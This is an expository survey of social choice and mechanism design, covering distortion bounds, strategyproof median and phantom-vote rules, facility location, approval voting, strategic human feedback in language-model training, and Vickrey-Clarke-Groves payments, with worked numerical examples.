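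The figures assume that a single voting rule is applied to all the ballots. If districts vote separately and pass on only their winners, the distortion is considerably larger, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021).

### When costs are distances

In many decisions, people want an option close to them, either physically, as with a library, or in political position. Researchers model these decisions by treating participants and options as points in a space and measuring each person's welfare loss by their distance from the chosen option. The aim is to minimise the total distance, and a rule's distortion is the total distance for the option it chooses divided by the lowest possible total. Distances put everyone's losses on a common scale, so researchers don't need to impose one.

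Two people choosing between two options are enough to show a loss. Suppose one person lives next to the park and the other lives halfway between the park and the library, slightly nearer the library. Their total distance to the library is almost three times their total distance to the park. If instead one person lives next to the library and the other lives near the halfway point, slightly nearer the park, the park's total is almost three times the library's. The ballots are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule that uses only rankings must choose the same option in both, and in one case that option is the worse one. No such rule can therefore have a distortion below 3. A coin toss lowers the distortion to 2, and no rule does better on this example.

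*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n participants. To see why it is no higher, suppose the library has the lowest total cost and Ann's favourite is the park. Ann lives at least as close to the park as to the library, so the distance between the two buildings is at most twice her distance from the library. Building the park instead of the library therefore adds at most that distance to the cost of each of the other n − 1 people, and nothing to Ann's. Averaged over everyone whose ballot the rule might draw, the added cost is at most 2(n − 1)/n times the library's total cost, so the expected total cost is at most 3 − 2/n times the library's.

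No strategyproof ranking rule can do better if there are three or more options and the designer does not know where they are. The argument uses Gibbard's theorem that every such rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Distances between 1 and 2 always satisfy the triangle inequality, so people can have any ranking, with any relative strengths of preference, and the theorem applies.

1. Suppose everyone ranks the park first. They may all live right next to it, which would make its total cost zero. A rule with finite distortion must then choose the park for certain.
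2. For the same reasons as with ex post efficiency, the mixture then can't include duple schemes, and each unilateral scheme must be a dictatorship.
3. The rule is therefore a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances. At least one person, say Cat, has a chance of 1/n or more. Let everyone else live at the park and let Cat live halfway between the park and the library, 1 unit from each, and name the library as her favourite.
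4. The park then costs 1 in total and the library costs 2(n − 1) + 1. The expected cost is at least 1 + 2(n − 1)/n, which is 3 − 2/n.

Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, obtained a matching figure by a different method. They showed that when the designer knows where the options are, no strategyproof ranking rule has a distortion below 7/3 for three people and three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle. This equals 3 − 2/n for n = 3. If ballots name only a favourite, their lower bound in d dimensions is 3 − 2/(d + 1). That bound comes from an example with d + 1 people, so it also equals 3 − 2/n.

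Strategyproof rules can do better if all the points lie on a known line, since this limits the possible rankings. The rule that chooses the middle ballot still has a distortion of 3 when the designer can build only at certain places. Feldman and colleagues designed the "spike" rule, which draws one ballot at random but favours ballots near the middle. Its distortion is 2, and no strategyproof rule has a lower one, even if people report their exact positions.

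For general spaces, researchers have looked for better ranking rules without requiring strategyproofness. No ranking rule can have a distortion below 2.1126. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rule so far, with a proven distortion of at most 2.1248. Earlier rules had reached 2.753, then 2.5, then 2.1441.

The new rule builds on a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly drawn voter decides which of the two wins. The rule chooses the winner by a lottery that gives each option the probability with which a player names it in equilibrium. This version has a distortion of 3. If one player draws two options from the lottery and the voter picks their favourite of the three, the distortion falls to 7/3. Cai and colleagues generalised the game further and searched for the best version. They credit OpenAI's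 GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis.

By the argument above, any ranking rule with a distortion below 3 − 2/n can be manipulated. For large groups, strategyproofness therefore raises the worst-case distortion from at most 2.1248 to nearly 3. This comparison favours the manipulable rules, because the 2.1248 bound holds only if people vote honestly.

### Allocating houses

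Suppose a housing office must assign one house to each of several people, who care only about which house they get. Under random priority, the office draws an order at random, and each person in turn receives their favourite among the remaining houses. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report does not affect which houses are left when their turn comes. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient ex post, because in any exchange the person who chose earliest would have to give up a house they preferred to any house the others received.

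The lottery can still be inefficient when people judge it before the draw. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all rank house A first and house C last, with utilities of 1 and 0. Ann values house B at 0.9, but Ben and Cat value it at only 0.1. Random priority gives each person an equal chance of each house, so Ann expects 0.63 and the other two expect 0.37 each. If Ann received B for certain and Ben and Cat tossed a coin for A, Ann would get 0.9 and the others would expect 0.5 each, raising the total from about 1.37 to 1.9. But suppose the office gave B to whoever reported a high value for it. Ben would not gain by exaggerating his value, because he would get 0.1 for certain instead of an expected 0.5, but people with intermediate values would have reason to misreport theirs to get the better lottery.

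The loss can grow with the number of people. Suppose 100 people rank 100 houses in the same order and all value the first house at 1. Ten keen people value the next nine houses at nearly 1 as well, while the other 90 value those nine at nearly 0. Nobody cares much about the remaining houses. The best assignment gives the first ten houses to the ten keen people, for a total of about 10. Under random priority, the first person to choose gets a utility of 1, and each of the next nine has a one-in-ten chance of being keen, so the expected total is about 1.9. With n people, of whom √n are keen, the best total is about √n, while the expected total under random priority stays below 2.

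### Accepting a little manipulation

A designer can limit how much anyone gains by lying rather than rule out every gain. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, studied the trade-off between manipulability and deficit for rules that use rankings and chance. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a rule's manipulability is the most expected utility any participant could gain by lying, so a strategyproof rule has a manipulability of 0. A rule's deficit is its worst-case shortfall from some goal. The goal must depend only on rankings, such as choosing the option with the most first-choice votes, so the deficit measures total utility only indirectly.

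The rules that have the lowest deficit for a given manipulability form a frontier. Suppose three people choose among three options, and the goal is to pick the one with the most first-choice votes. Random dictatorship is at one end of the frontier. Its worst case is a two-to-one split, where the more popular option has 2/3 of the first-choice votes but the rule's choice has an expected share of only 5/9, so the deficit is 1/9. Plurality voting with ties broken at random is at the other end, with no deficit but a manipulability of 1/3. If the votes split three ways, each option has a one-third chance of winning, so a voter who likes their second choice almost as much as their first expects a utility of nearly 2/3 from voting honestly. If they vote for their second choice instead, it wins and they get nearly 1.

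A designer can also choose between these two rules by tossing a coin. The resulting rule has half the manipulability of plurality voting (1/6) and half the deficit of random dictatorship (1/18). In this case, mixtures of the two rules make up the whole frontier.

When two rules are mixed, the mixture's manipulability and deficit are no higher than the two rules' weighted averages. The frontier is therefore convex, so the first small step away from strategyproofness reduces the deficit at least as much as any later step of the same size. Mennle and Seuken also proved that the frontier always consists of finitely many straight segments. When the goal is to choose the option that the fewest people rank last, the frontier bends at manipulabilities of 1/21 and 1/12 before reaching zero deficit at 1/2, so mixing the rules at its two ends is not optimal.

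### Learning from several people's feedback

The same conflict arises when developers train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to estimate how much each person values different features of an answer. They then train the model to produce answers that score well on these estimates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats the people giving feedback as strategic participants.

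In one example, answer A has 1/2 unit of each of two features, and answer B has 3/4 of a unit of the first and none of the second. One person values only the first feature and the other values only the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total welfare of 1 against 3/4 for B. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, B wins, which raises that person's welfare from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers the true total from 1 to 3/4.

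Kleine Buening and colleagues state that with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. For methods without chance, this follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The method must be a dictatorship, and the dictator's favourite may give everyone else nothing, while an option the dictator likes almost as much would give each of them a utility of 1. If chance is allowed, their proof has a gap, because it treats every rule that uses one person's ballot as a dictatorship. Picking at random between one person's top two options is also strategyproof, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out, and would do well in the proof's example. The bound still holds for ranking rules if there are enough options, because some place on the ballot must then have very little probability, and the option that everyone likes can be in that place. Drawing one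 person at random and following their preferences always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare if utilities can't be negative.

A better guarantee is possible if the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. For each feature, the developers can take the median of the participants' estimated values and train the model to show as much of the feature as possible if the median is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so nobody could gain by lying if the estimates were exact. In practice, the developers estimate these values from a limited number of comparisons. With d features and n comparisons per person, the possible gain from lying is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour.

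Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the welfare loss when people are honest, at order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with a similar coverage factor on the second term. The bound shrinks as the number of people, k, grows, provided the number of comparisons per person, n, grows faster than k². But their proof assumes that the median value approaches the average as the group grows, which is true if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If 51% of people mildly like a feature and 49% strongly dislike it, the median stays positive however many people take part, and the model shows as much of the feature as it can.

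## Which restrictions on preferences let truthful voting also maximise welfare?

A designer who can rule out some preferences may find strategyproof voting rules that aren't dictatorships, but usually none of these rules always chooses the option with the highest total utility. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) proved in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* that this remains true when the designer restricts preferences. Such a rule can maximise total utility only if people's rankings alone determine which option has the highest total.

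### The median rule

Suppose again that the park, the library and the pool stand along a street, in that order from left to right. Ann, Ben and Cat then have single-peaked preferences, and the median rule picks the library, the middle of their three favourites.

Ann's favourite, the park, is to the left of the library. If she names the library instead, the median doesn't change. If she names the pool, the median moves to the pool, her least favourite. In general, people on one side of the median can shift it only by naming a favourite on the other side, which moves it away from them. Anyone whose favourite is the median already has what they want. The rule is therefore strategyproof.

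*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black, who introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, with showing this. Black also showed that the median beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. In a vote against an option to its right, for example, the person in the middle and everyone to the left prefer the median, and they make up more than half of the voters. With an even number of people, there are two middle favourites, and a rule that always takes the left one is still strategyproof.

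### Moulin's phantom votes

The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people with single-peaked preferences report only their favourite option. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof and Pareto-efficient and treats everyone alike, it chooses the median of the n real votes and n − 1 fixed votes, which later writers call phantoms. With three people there are two phantoms, and their positions determine the rule.

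| Position of the two phantoms | Choice |
|---|---|
| One at each end of the street | The middle favourite |
| Both at the left end | The leftmost favourite |
| Both at the library | The library, unless all three favourites are on the same side of it, in which case the nearest of them |

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki et al., 2021) explains in three steps why no other kind of rule works.

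1. Suppose Ann's favourite is to the left of the outcome and she reports the far left end instead. The outcome can't move left, because some single-peaked preferences with her favourite would make that a gain. It can't move right either, because a person whose true favourite is the far left end would then gain by reporting Ann's favourite. So it stays where it is.
2. If the outcome is nobody's favourite, everyone to its left can therefore move to the left end, and everyone to its right can move to the right end, without changing it. The outcome then depends only on how many people are at the right end. Write a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ for the outcomes with 0, 1, ..., n people there. These values never fall as the number rises, and they are the phantoms.
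3. If k favourites are to the right of the outcome, the outcome is aₖ. The n − k favourites on the left and the k phantoms before aₖ make n votes at or to the left of it. The k favourites on the right and the n − k phantoms after aₖ make n votes at or to the right. The outcome is therefore the median. A similar count covers an outcome that is somebody's favourite.

This gives n + 1 phantoms. In a Pareto-efficient rule, the first and last are at opposite ends of the street and cancel out, leaving n − 1.

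The first step relies on preferences that may fall off faster on one side of a person's favourite point than on the other. If everyone prefers nearer points, more rules are strategyproof, as Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*. Suppose the town can build at only two sites, and it picks the one nearer to the point that one person reports as their favourite. This rule is strategyproof if that person always prefers the nearer site. But if they dislike going left more than going right, they may prefer the further site and misreport to get it.

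*Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2017) shows that a series of yes-or-no votes can reproduce every rule in Moulin's family that always picks a unanimous favourite, so a legislature can use such a rule without mentioning phantoms. The options come up from left to right, and voting stops at the first one that gets enough support. The number of votes needed to stop at an option is n minus the number of phantoms at or to the left of it, so it falls as the voting goes on. Voting honestly means saying no until your favourite comes up and yes from then on, and nobody gains by departing from this if the others also switch from no to yes at most once. The paper cites Nebraska, where a simple majority of the legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation, larger increases of up to 5% need three quarters, and anything above that needs a referendum.

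### Beyond a straight line

The median also works on a road network without loops, called a tree. Schummer and Vohra proved in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (2001) that a strategyproof rule that can choose any point on a tree must act as a median with phantoms along every path, and that the rules for overlapping paths must agree. In 2007 Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe extended the analysis to median spaces, such as lines and trees, in which any three points have exactly one point that lies between each pair of them.

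Dasgupta and Maskin approached the question through majority rule, which chooses the option that beats every other in a two-way vote. In a Condorcet cycle, no such option exists. Suppose a third of voters rank the options park, library, pool, another third rank them library, pool, park, and the rest rank them pool, park, library. Two thirds then prefer the park to the library, two thirds prefer the library to the pool, and two thirds prefer the pool to the park. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that for a very large electorate, in which ties almost never occur, majority rule is strategyproof and always produces a winner exactly when the domain doesn't contain three rankings of this kind.

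No person or group can gain by lying on their ballots. Suppose the park wins, and some people who all prefer the library to the park change their ballots to make the library win. Everyone who prefers the park has kept the same ballot, and they are still a majority, so the library can't beat the park.

Other restrictions besides single-peaked preferences also rule out these cycles. For example, it is enough that every group of three candidates includes one whom no voter ranks between the other two. Majority rule is the only rule that works on any such domain if the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, respect unanimous preferences and never change its choice when a losing candidate drops out.

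### Where dictatorship returns

These possibilities disappear if the street becomes a circle. Schummer and Vohra's example is choosing the time of a meeting. Suppose Ann would like a call at midnight, Ben at 10:00 and Cat at 19:00, and each minds a time in proportion to its distance in hours from their favourite, going the shorter way round the clock. The total distance is 14 hours for Cat's time, 15 for Ann's and 19 for Ben's, so a rule that minimises the total chooses 19:00, five hours from Ann's favourite. If Ann reports 02:00 instead, the reported totals are 15 hours for 02:00, 16 for 19:00 and 17 for 10:00. The rule then chooses 02:00, two hours from her true favourite.

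Schummer and Vohra proved that every deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose any point on a circle is a dictatorship. Along any short arc, the rule must act as a median with phantoms. Because the arcs overlap all the way around the circle, each phantom must be at one end of its arc, so the rule always chooses some voter's favourite point. They then showed that it must always be the same voter's favourite.

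If the network is a ring road with a side street, one person is a dictator whenever their favourite is on the ring, but others may have influence when it is on the side street. For example, if anyone's favourite is on the ring, a rule can choose the point on the ring closest to Ann's favourite. If everyone's favourite is on the side street, it can choose the favourite closest to the ring. On a circle with a limited number of sites, Dokow, Feldman and colleagues found in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles* that everyone can affect the outcome, although the rule is still close to a dictatorship.

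A dictator on a circle can make the total distance about n times as long as necessary. Random dictatorship gives an expected total of at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum, because the distance between any two people is at most the sum of their distances to the best point. The earlier figure of 3 − 2/n applied when people might live far from even their favourite option, whereas here each person's favourite option is where they live.

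Dictatorship can also be unavoidable on domains with very few rankings, as Navin Aswal, Shurojit Chatterji and Arunava Sen showed in *Dictatorial Domains* (2003). Two options are connected if some permitted ranking puts one first and the other second, and another does the reverse. A domain is linked if the options can be ordered so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. On a linked domain, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous favourites is a dictatorship. With m options, 4m − 6 rankings can be enough, which for ten options is 34 out of more than 3.6 million. Single-peaked preferences avoid this because each option is connected only to its neighbours on the line.

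### When the median also gives the highest total

Suppose a building must be placed on a line, and each person's loss is their distance from it. If the building moves right from the median, at least half of the people end up further away by the full length of the move, and nobody else gets closer by more than that length. The same holds for a move to the left. The median therefore minimises total distance, so requiring strategyproofness does not reduce welfare.

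This depends on an extra metre being equally bad for everyone. In the neighbourhood example, the median rule picks the library, which has the highest total, 14. If Ann's utilities were (10, 1, 0), her ranking would be the same and her preferences would still be single-peaked, but the median rule would pick the library even though its total would be 10 and the park's 12. No other strategyproof rule without chance would pick the best building in both cases, because the rankings are identical. Single-peaked preferences therefore allow a strategyproof rule that is not dictatorial, but the median rule still ignores how strongly people prefer one building to another.

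The loss can also grow faster than the distance, for example as its square. If three people's favourite points are 0, 0 and 1, the best choice is then the mean, 1/3, with a total loss of 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. The median, 0, has a total loss of 1. The mean isn't strategyproof, because the person at 1 could report 3 and move the mean to 1. In a 1907 letter quoted by Gershkov and colleagues, the statistician Francis Galton objected that averaging would give "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

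The total squared distance from the median is never more than twice the minimum possible. The total squared distance from any point equals the total from the mean plus n times the squared gap between that point and the mean. Since the median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, the added term can't exceed the total from the mean. The ratio approaches 2 when people split almost evenly between 0 and 1. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case ratio.

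### Choosing the best rule for a given prior

A designer who knows roughly where people's favourites lie can place the phantoms to reduce the loss. If the favourites are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and loss is measured by squared distance, the best strategyproof rule spaces the phantoms evenly. Jennings and colleagues proved this for rules that treat everyone alike and can choose any point. With three people, the phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3. If the favourites are 0, 0 and 1, the median of the three favourites and two phantoms is 1/3, which is also the mean of the favourites.

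To see where the even spacing comes from, suppose the outcome is x and k of the n favourites are to its right. Under this prior, the favourites on the right average (1 + x)/2 and those on the left average x/2. The expected mean of all the favourites is therefore x/2 + k/(2n). This equals x when x = k/n, so the phantom should be at k/n.

The rule can do worse than the ordinary median in some cases. If the favourites are 0, 0 and 0.1, it chooses 0.1, for a loss of 0.02. The median's loss is 0.01, and the lowest possible is about 0.007. The rule's worst-case ratio is therefore higher than the median's, even though its average loss under the prior is lower.

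Gershkov and colleagues apply similar reasoning to other priors and to a fixed list of options. Each person has a private number, such as their income, and people with higher numbers prefer options later in the list. Utility rises linearly with this number, and faster for later options, so the option with the highest total utility depends on the average number. A strategyproof rule can't use that average directly, but the series of votes shows how many people want to stop at each option. The best rule stops at an option if, given how many people want to stop there, the expected average is too low to justify the next option.

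For example, suppose there are three options and each person's private number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. People below 1/3 prefer the first option, people above 2/3 prefer the third, and the rest prefer the second. The best rule then stops at the first option if two thirds of people want to. Otherwise, it stops at the second if one third want to.

Thresholds that change along the list can protect a compromise. In another of their examples, everyone likes their favourite only slightly more than their second choice, but strongly dislikes their last choice. When some people favour the first of three options and others the third, only the middle option avoids a large loss. The designer should therefore require unanimity to choose either extreme, which is impossible with a single fixed majority requirement.

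The number of possible rules grows quickly. In 1991 the 658 members of the German parliament chose the seat of government from four options, which allows 47,698,420 different rules of Moulin's kind. But in a large electorate, a single threshold comes close to the highest total welfare if people's private numbers are independent. That threshold is the share of people whose number is below the mean, and the vote should stop when the share who want to stop reaches it.

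Gershkov and colleagues give an example in which richer people want more of something and incomes follow the lognormal distribution that economists often use. The threshold is then between 58% and 68% for the levels of inequality usual in Western democracies. At the level in the United States it is two thirds, so spending should keep rising as long as more than a third of voters want more. The threshold is above half because the mean income is higher than the median.

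For a public service whose cost everyone shares equally, they calculate that simple majority rule achieves a share (m/µ)(2 − m/µ) of the highest possible total welfare, where m is the median of people's private numbers and µ is the mean. If those numbers are as unequal as American incomes, m/µ is about 0.70 and the share is about 91%. When people's preferences depend on a shared condition, such as a recession, even a large electorate needs thresholds that decrease along the list instead of a single threshold.

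### Two dimensions and several buildings

A town can choose a site for a building by taking the median of people's east-west positions and the median of their north-south positions. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for people who want the building as close as possible, because lying about either coordinate can't bring the building closer in that direction. If people walk along a grid of streets, each person's distance is the sum of the east-west and north-south distances, so the rule also minimises the total distance walked.

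If people travel in a straight line, the rule may not minimise total distance. Suppose 50 people live one kilometre east of a crossroads, 50 live one kilometre north of it, and one person lives at the crossroads. The east-west and north-south medians are both at the crossroads, so the rule builds there and the total distance is 100 kilometres. Building halfway between the two groups would reduce it to about 71.4 kilometres.

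The ratio of 1.4 is close to the worst case. The grid route between two points is at least as long as the straight line and at most √2 times as long. Since the coordinate-wise median minimises the total grid distance, its total straight-line distance is at most √2, or about 1.41, times the minimum. Sumit Goel and Wade Hann-Caruthers proved in 2023 that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a lower worst-case ratio. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) lists the best ratios for more general measures of the total cost as an open problem.

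Building more than one facility makes the problem harder because each person cares only about the nearest one. The simplest strategyproof rule for two facilities on a street builds at the leftmost and rightmost people's positions. Suppose one person lives at 0, eight people at 1 and one person at 1,000. The rule builds at 0 and 1,000, for a total distance of 8, although building at 1 and 1,000 would have given a total of 1. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) that, with n people, this rule's total distance can be up to n − 2 times the minimum, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio. A randomised rule lowers the ratio to at most 4. It builds the first facility where a randomly drawn person lives, and the second where another person lives, drawn with probability proportional to their distance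 from the first facility. With three or more facilities, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike can guarantee any fixed ratio.

People may also want a facility, such as a waste plant, to be far away. Such preferences are single-dipped, meaning that people like a site more the further it is from their home in either direction. One strategyproof rule holds a majority vote between the two ends of the street. Suppose 51 people live just to the right of the middle and 49 live at the left end. The 51 vote for the left end, although the total distance from the plant would be almost three times as great if it were at the right end. Chan and colleagues report that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a worst-case ratio of the greatest possible total distance to the total it achieves below 3.

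### Options that are simply good or bad

Strategyproofness is compatible with maximising total utility when every option is worth either 1 or 0 to each person. Under approval voting, people approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins, with ties broken by a fixed order. If everyone approves exactly the options worth 1 to them, an option's number of approvals equals its total utility, so the winner has the highest total.

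Voting honestly is also always best for the voter. Suppose Ann votes honestly and the library wins. If the library is worth 1 to her, she can't do better. If it is worth 0, she could gain only by making an option she likes win instead. But she has already approved every option she likes and hasn't approved the library, so changing her vote can't add approvals to those options or take any from the library. The library would therefore still beat every option she likes.

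The argument fails if Ann has a middle option. If she values the park at 9, the library at 5 and the third option at 0, she might approve both the park and the library, and her approval of the library could make it beat the park. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, nevertheless found approval voting to be the most strategyproof of the voting systems that use a single ballot without rankings.

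Truthful voting can still maximise welfare when some people have stronger preferences than others, if the designer knows how much each person has at stake. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (2021) gives a version in which each person's approval and disapproval carry fixed, publicly known weights. A person with ten times as much at stake can then count ten times as much, and the rule remains strategyproof because nobody can change their own weights.

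Vorsatz proved in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* that when people only sort options into good and bad, approval voting is the only strategyproof rule that treats all people alike, treats all options alike, and always lets extra support break a tie. Approval voting can still leave a minority with nothing, since if 51 people like only the park and 49 like only the library, the park always wins. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) found in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* that no rule using chance can keep the advantages of approval voting and also give each of n people at least a 1/n chance of an option they like.

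### Limiting strength of preference instead of rankings

A designer can also allow every ranking but restrict the utilities behind it. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) calls a rule strategyproof for a set of utilities if nobody with utilities in that set can gain by lying. One of the rules he studied chooses an option for certain if all but at most k voters name it as their favourite, where k is less than half the number of voters. Otherwise it uses random dictatorship.

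Suppose the library is Ann's second choice and is one vote short of winning for certain. If she votes for it, she gets it. If she votes for her true favourite, she faces a lottery among the library, her favourite and the choices of the k other people who didn't vote for the library. Those k people may all have chosen her least favourite option. Voting honestly is always best for her if the gap in value between her first and second choices is at least k times the gap between her second and last.

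In the neighbourhood, k can be 1, so any building with two votes wins. When Ben votes for the library and Cat for the pool, Ann expects (9 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 4.7, from an honest vote and gets 5 by voting for the library, so she does better by lying. If her utilities were (10, 1, 0), she would do better by voting honestly, which would give her about 3.7 on average instead of 1.

Lederer's aim was to use less chance, not to raise total utility. But if each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, any option this rule chooses for certain also has the highest total. Under his condition, a person's second choice is then worth at most 1/(k + 1) to them. Any rival to the winner is the favourite of at most k people and worth at most 1/(k + 1) to each of the rest, so its total cannot exceed the winner's.

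Lederer proved that with four or more options, no strategyproof rule can choose the option that beats every other by majority whenever there is one. This holds even if each ranking goes with only one possible set of utilities, provided this restriction treats all options alike. With three options, such a rule exists if everyone's utility for their second choice is exactly halfway between their utilities for the other two. If people may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that is Pareto-efficient after the draw can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

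## How do payments make truth-telling and maximum welfare compatible?

When a mechanism can charge people, an outcome consists of a building and the amount each person pays. Economists usually assume that utility is quasi-linear, meaning it equals the value a participant places on the building minus what they pay. If one point on the neighbourhood's scale stands for $1,000, Ann gets a utility of 5 from a free library and 4 from one that costs her $1,000.

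Quasi-linear utility, like single-peakedness, restricts preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order, but nobody with quasi-linear utility prefers paying $1,000 for a library to getting the same library free. People can still like the buildings themselves in any order and to any degree.

Payments also let rankings reflect strength of preference. A deterministic strategyproof voting rule has to treat Ann's utilities of (9, 5, 0) and (9, 1, 0) alike, but a price can distinguish them. If the library is worth 5 to her, she prefers a free library to a park that costs her $5,000. If it is worth 1, she prefers the park. The mechanism now maximises total value in money, which matches total utility only if a dollar adds the same utility for everyone.

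### The second-price auction

The idea began with auctions. If the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction pays their own bid, nobody wants to bid their full value, because winning would then bring no gain. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, calculated that when N bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value in equilibrium. The object still goes to the person who values it most, but it may not when the bidders' values come from different ranges.

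Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. Suppose a piano is worth $90 to Ann, $60 to Ben and $20 to Cat. If all three bid honestly, Ann wins and pays $60. Her bid only determines whether she gets the piano at that price. If she bid less than $60, she would miss out on a $30 gain, and any other bid above $60 would change nothing. If Ben bid $100, she could win only by paying $10 more than the piano is worth to her. Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the others bid.

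Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but this would not be an improvement because Ben could then bid $95, win the piano for Cat's bid of $20 and gain $40, although Ann values it more.

### Public goods and companies

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied similar reasoning to goods that everyone shares. People understate their benefit from these goods if the government taxes them in proportion to the benefit they report. Clarke's scheme instead first assigns each person a share of the cost of every unit. People then report what each unit is worth to them, and the government provides every unit whose total reported value covers its cost.

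Suppose street lamps cost $30 each, Ann's assigned share is $10, and Ben and Cat together value the first four lamps at $40, $22, $14 and $5. If Ann reported nothing, the government would count $10 per lamp for her, put up two lamps and charge her $20. She can change the number by reporting her own values, and for each lamp added or removed, her payment changes by the part of its cost that the others' values don't cover. A third lamp would cost her another $16 ($30 minus $14), so she wants it only if it is worth at least that much to her. Giving up the second lamp would save her $8. These amounts depend on Ben and Cat's reports, not Ann's, so she does best to report her true values.

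*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies the same problem in a company whose head divides resources among its divisions. Each manager knows their own division's prospects and may exaggerate them to get more resources. Groves proposed that each manager keep their own division's profit and also receive the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a constant. Every manager then wants the company's total profit to be as high as possible.

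Ordinary profit sharing has the same effect, but it lowers every manager's pay when one performs badly. Under Groves's scheme, a manager's bonus depends on the other managers' reports but not on how well they carry out their plans. Groves proved that honesty is each manager's best response when the others are honest. When participants only report what each option is worth to them, the same kind of payment makes honesty best whatever the others do.

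### Why honesty is the best report

A Groves mechanism chooses the option with the highest total of reported values. It charges Ann

h − (the others' total reported value for the chosen option),

where h may depend on the others' reports but not on hers. Her utility is her true value for the chosen option minus this payment, which is

(her true value + the others' reported values) − h.

If Ann reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the option that maximizes the expression in brackets. No lie can make it larger, and she can't affect h, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If Ben and Cat lie, the expression includes their false values, but honesty still gives Ann the best result she can get.

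The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism sets h to the highest total the others could have had without Ann, so she pays the loss she imposes on them. In the piano auction, Ben would have had $60 of value without her and has none with her, so she pays $60. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle as charging each person the cost of their choice to everyone else.

In the neighbourhood, the library wins with a total of 14 when everyone reports honestly. Without Ann, the pool would win with 10, while Ben and Cat get 9 from the library, so Ann pays 1. Without Ben, the park would win with 11, while Ann and Cat get 8 from the library, so Ben pays 3. Without Cat, the library would still win, so she pays nothing.

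Each person in effect faces a price for every building, set by the others' reports. The table subtracts these prices from the true values.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 − 8 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 − 0 = 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Cat | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

All three now do best with the library, although only Ben favoured it when the buildings were free. Ann can still get the park by reporting (10, 0, 0), but she would pay 8 and end up with 1 instead of 4. Cat can get the pool by reporting (0, 0, 10), but she would pay 7 for something worth 6 to her.

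Ann's three results are the totals 11, 14 and 10, each reduced by 10. Ben's and Cat's are the same totals, each reduced by 11. Since each person gets the total minus a fixed amount, everyone does best when the total is highest. If no building has negative value to anyone, nobody ends up with less than zero, because adding a participant can't lower the highest total.

### Whether other payments would work

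There are many Groves mechanisms, because h can be anything that doesn't depend on the participant's own report. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no other payments make the welfare-maximising choice strategyproof. According to *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020), Green and Laffont proved this for unrestricted values and for continuous ones, and Mark Walker proved it for concave ones in 1978. In 1979, Bengt Holmström showed that the result holds whenever the domain is smoothly connected, meaning that a smooth path of possible values links any two possible sets of values.

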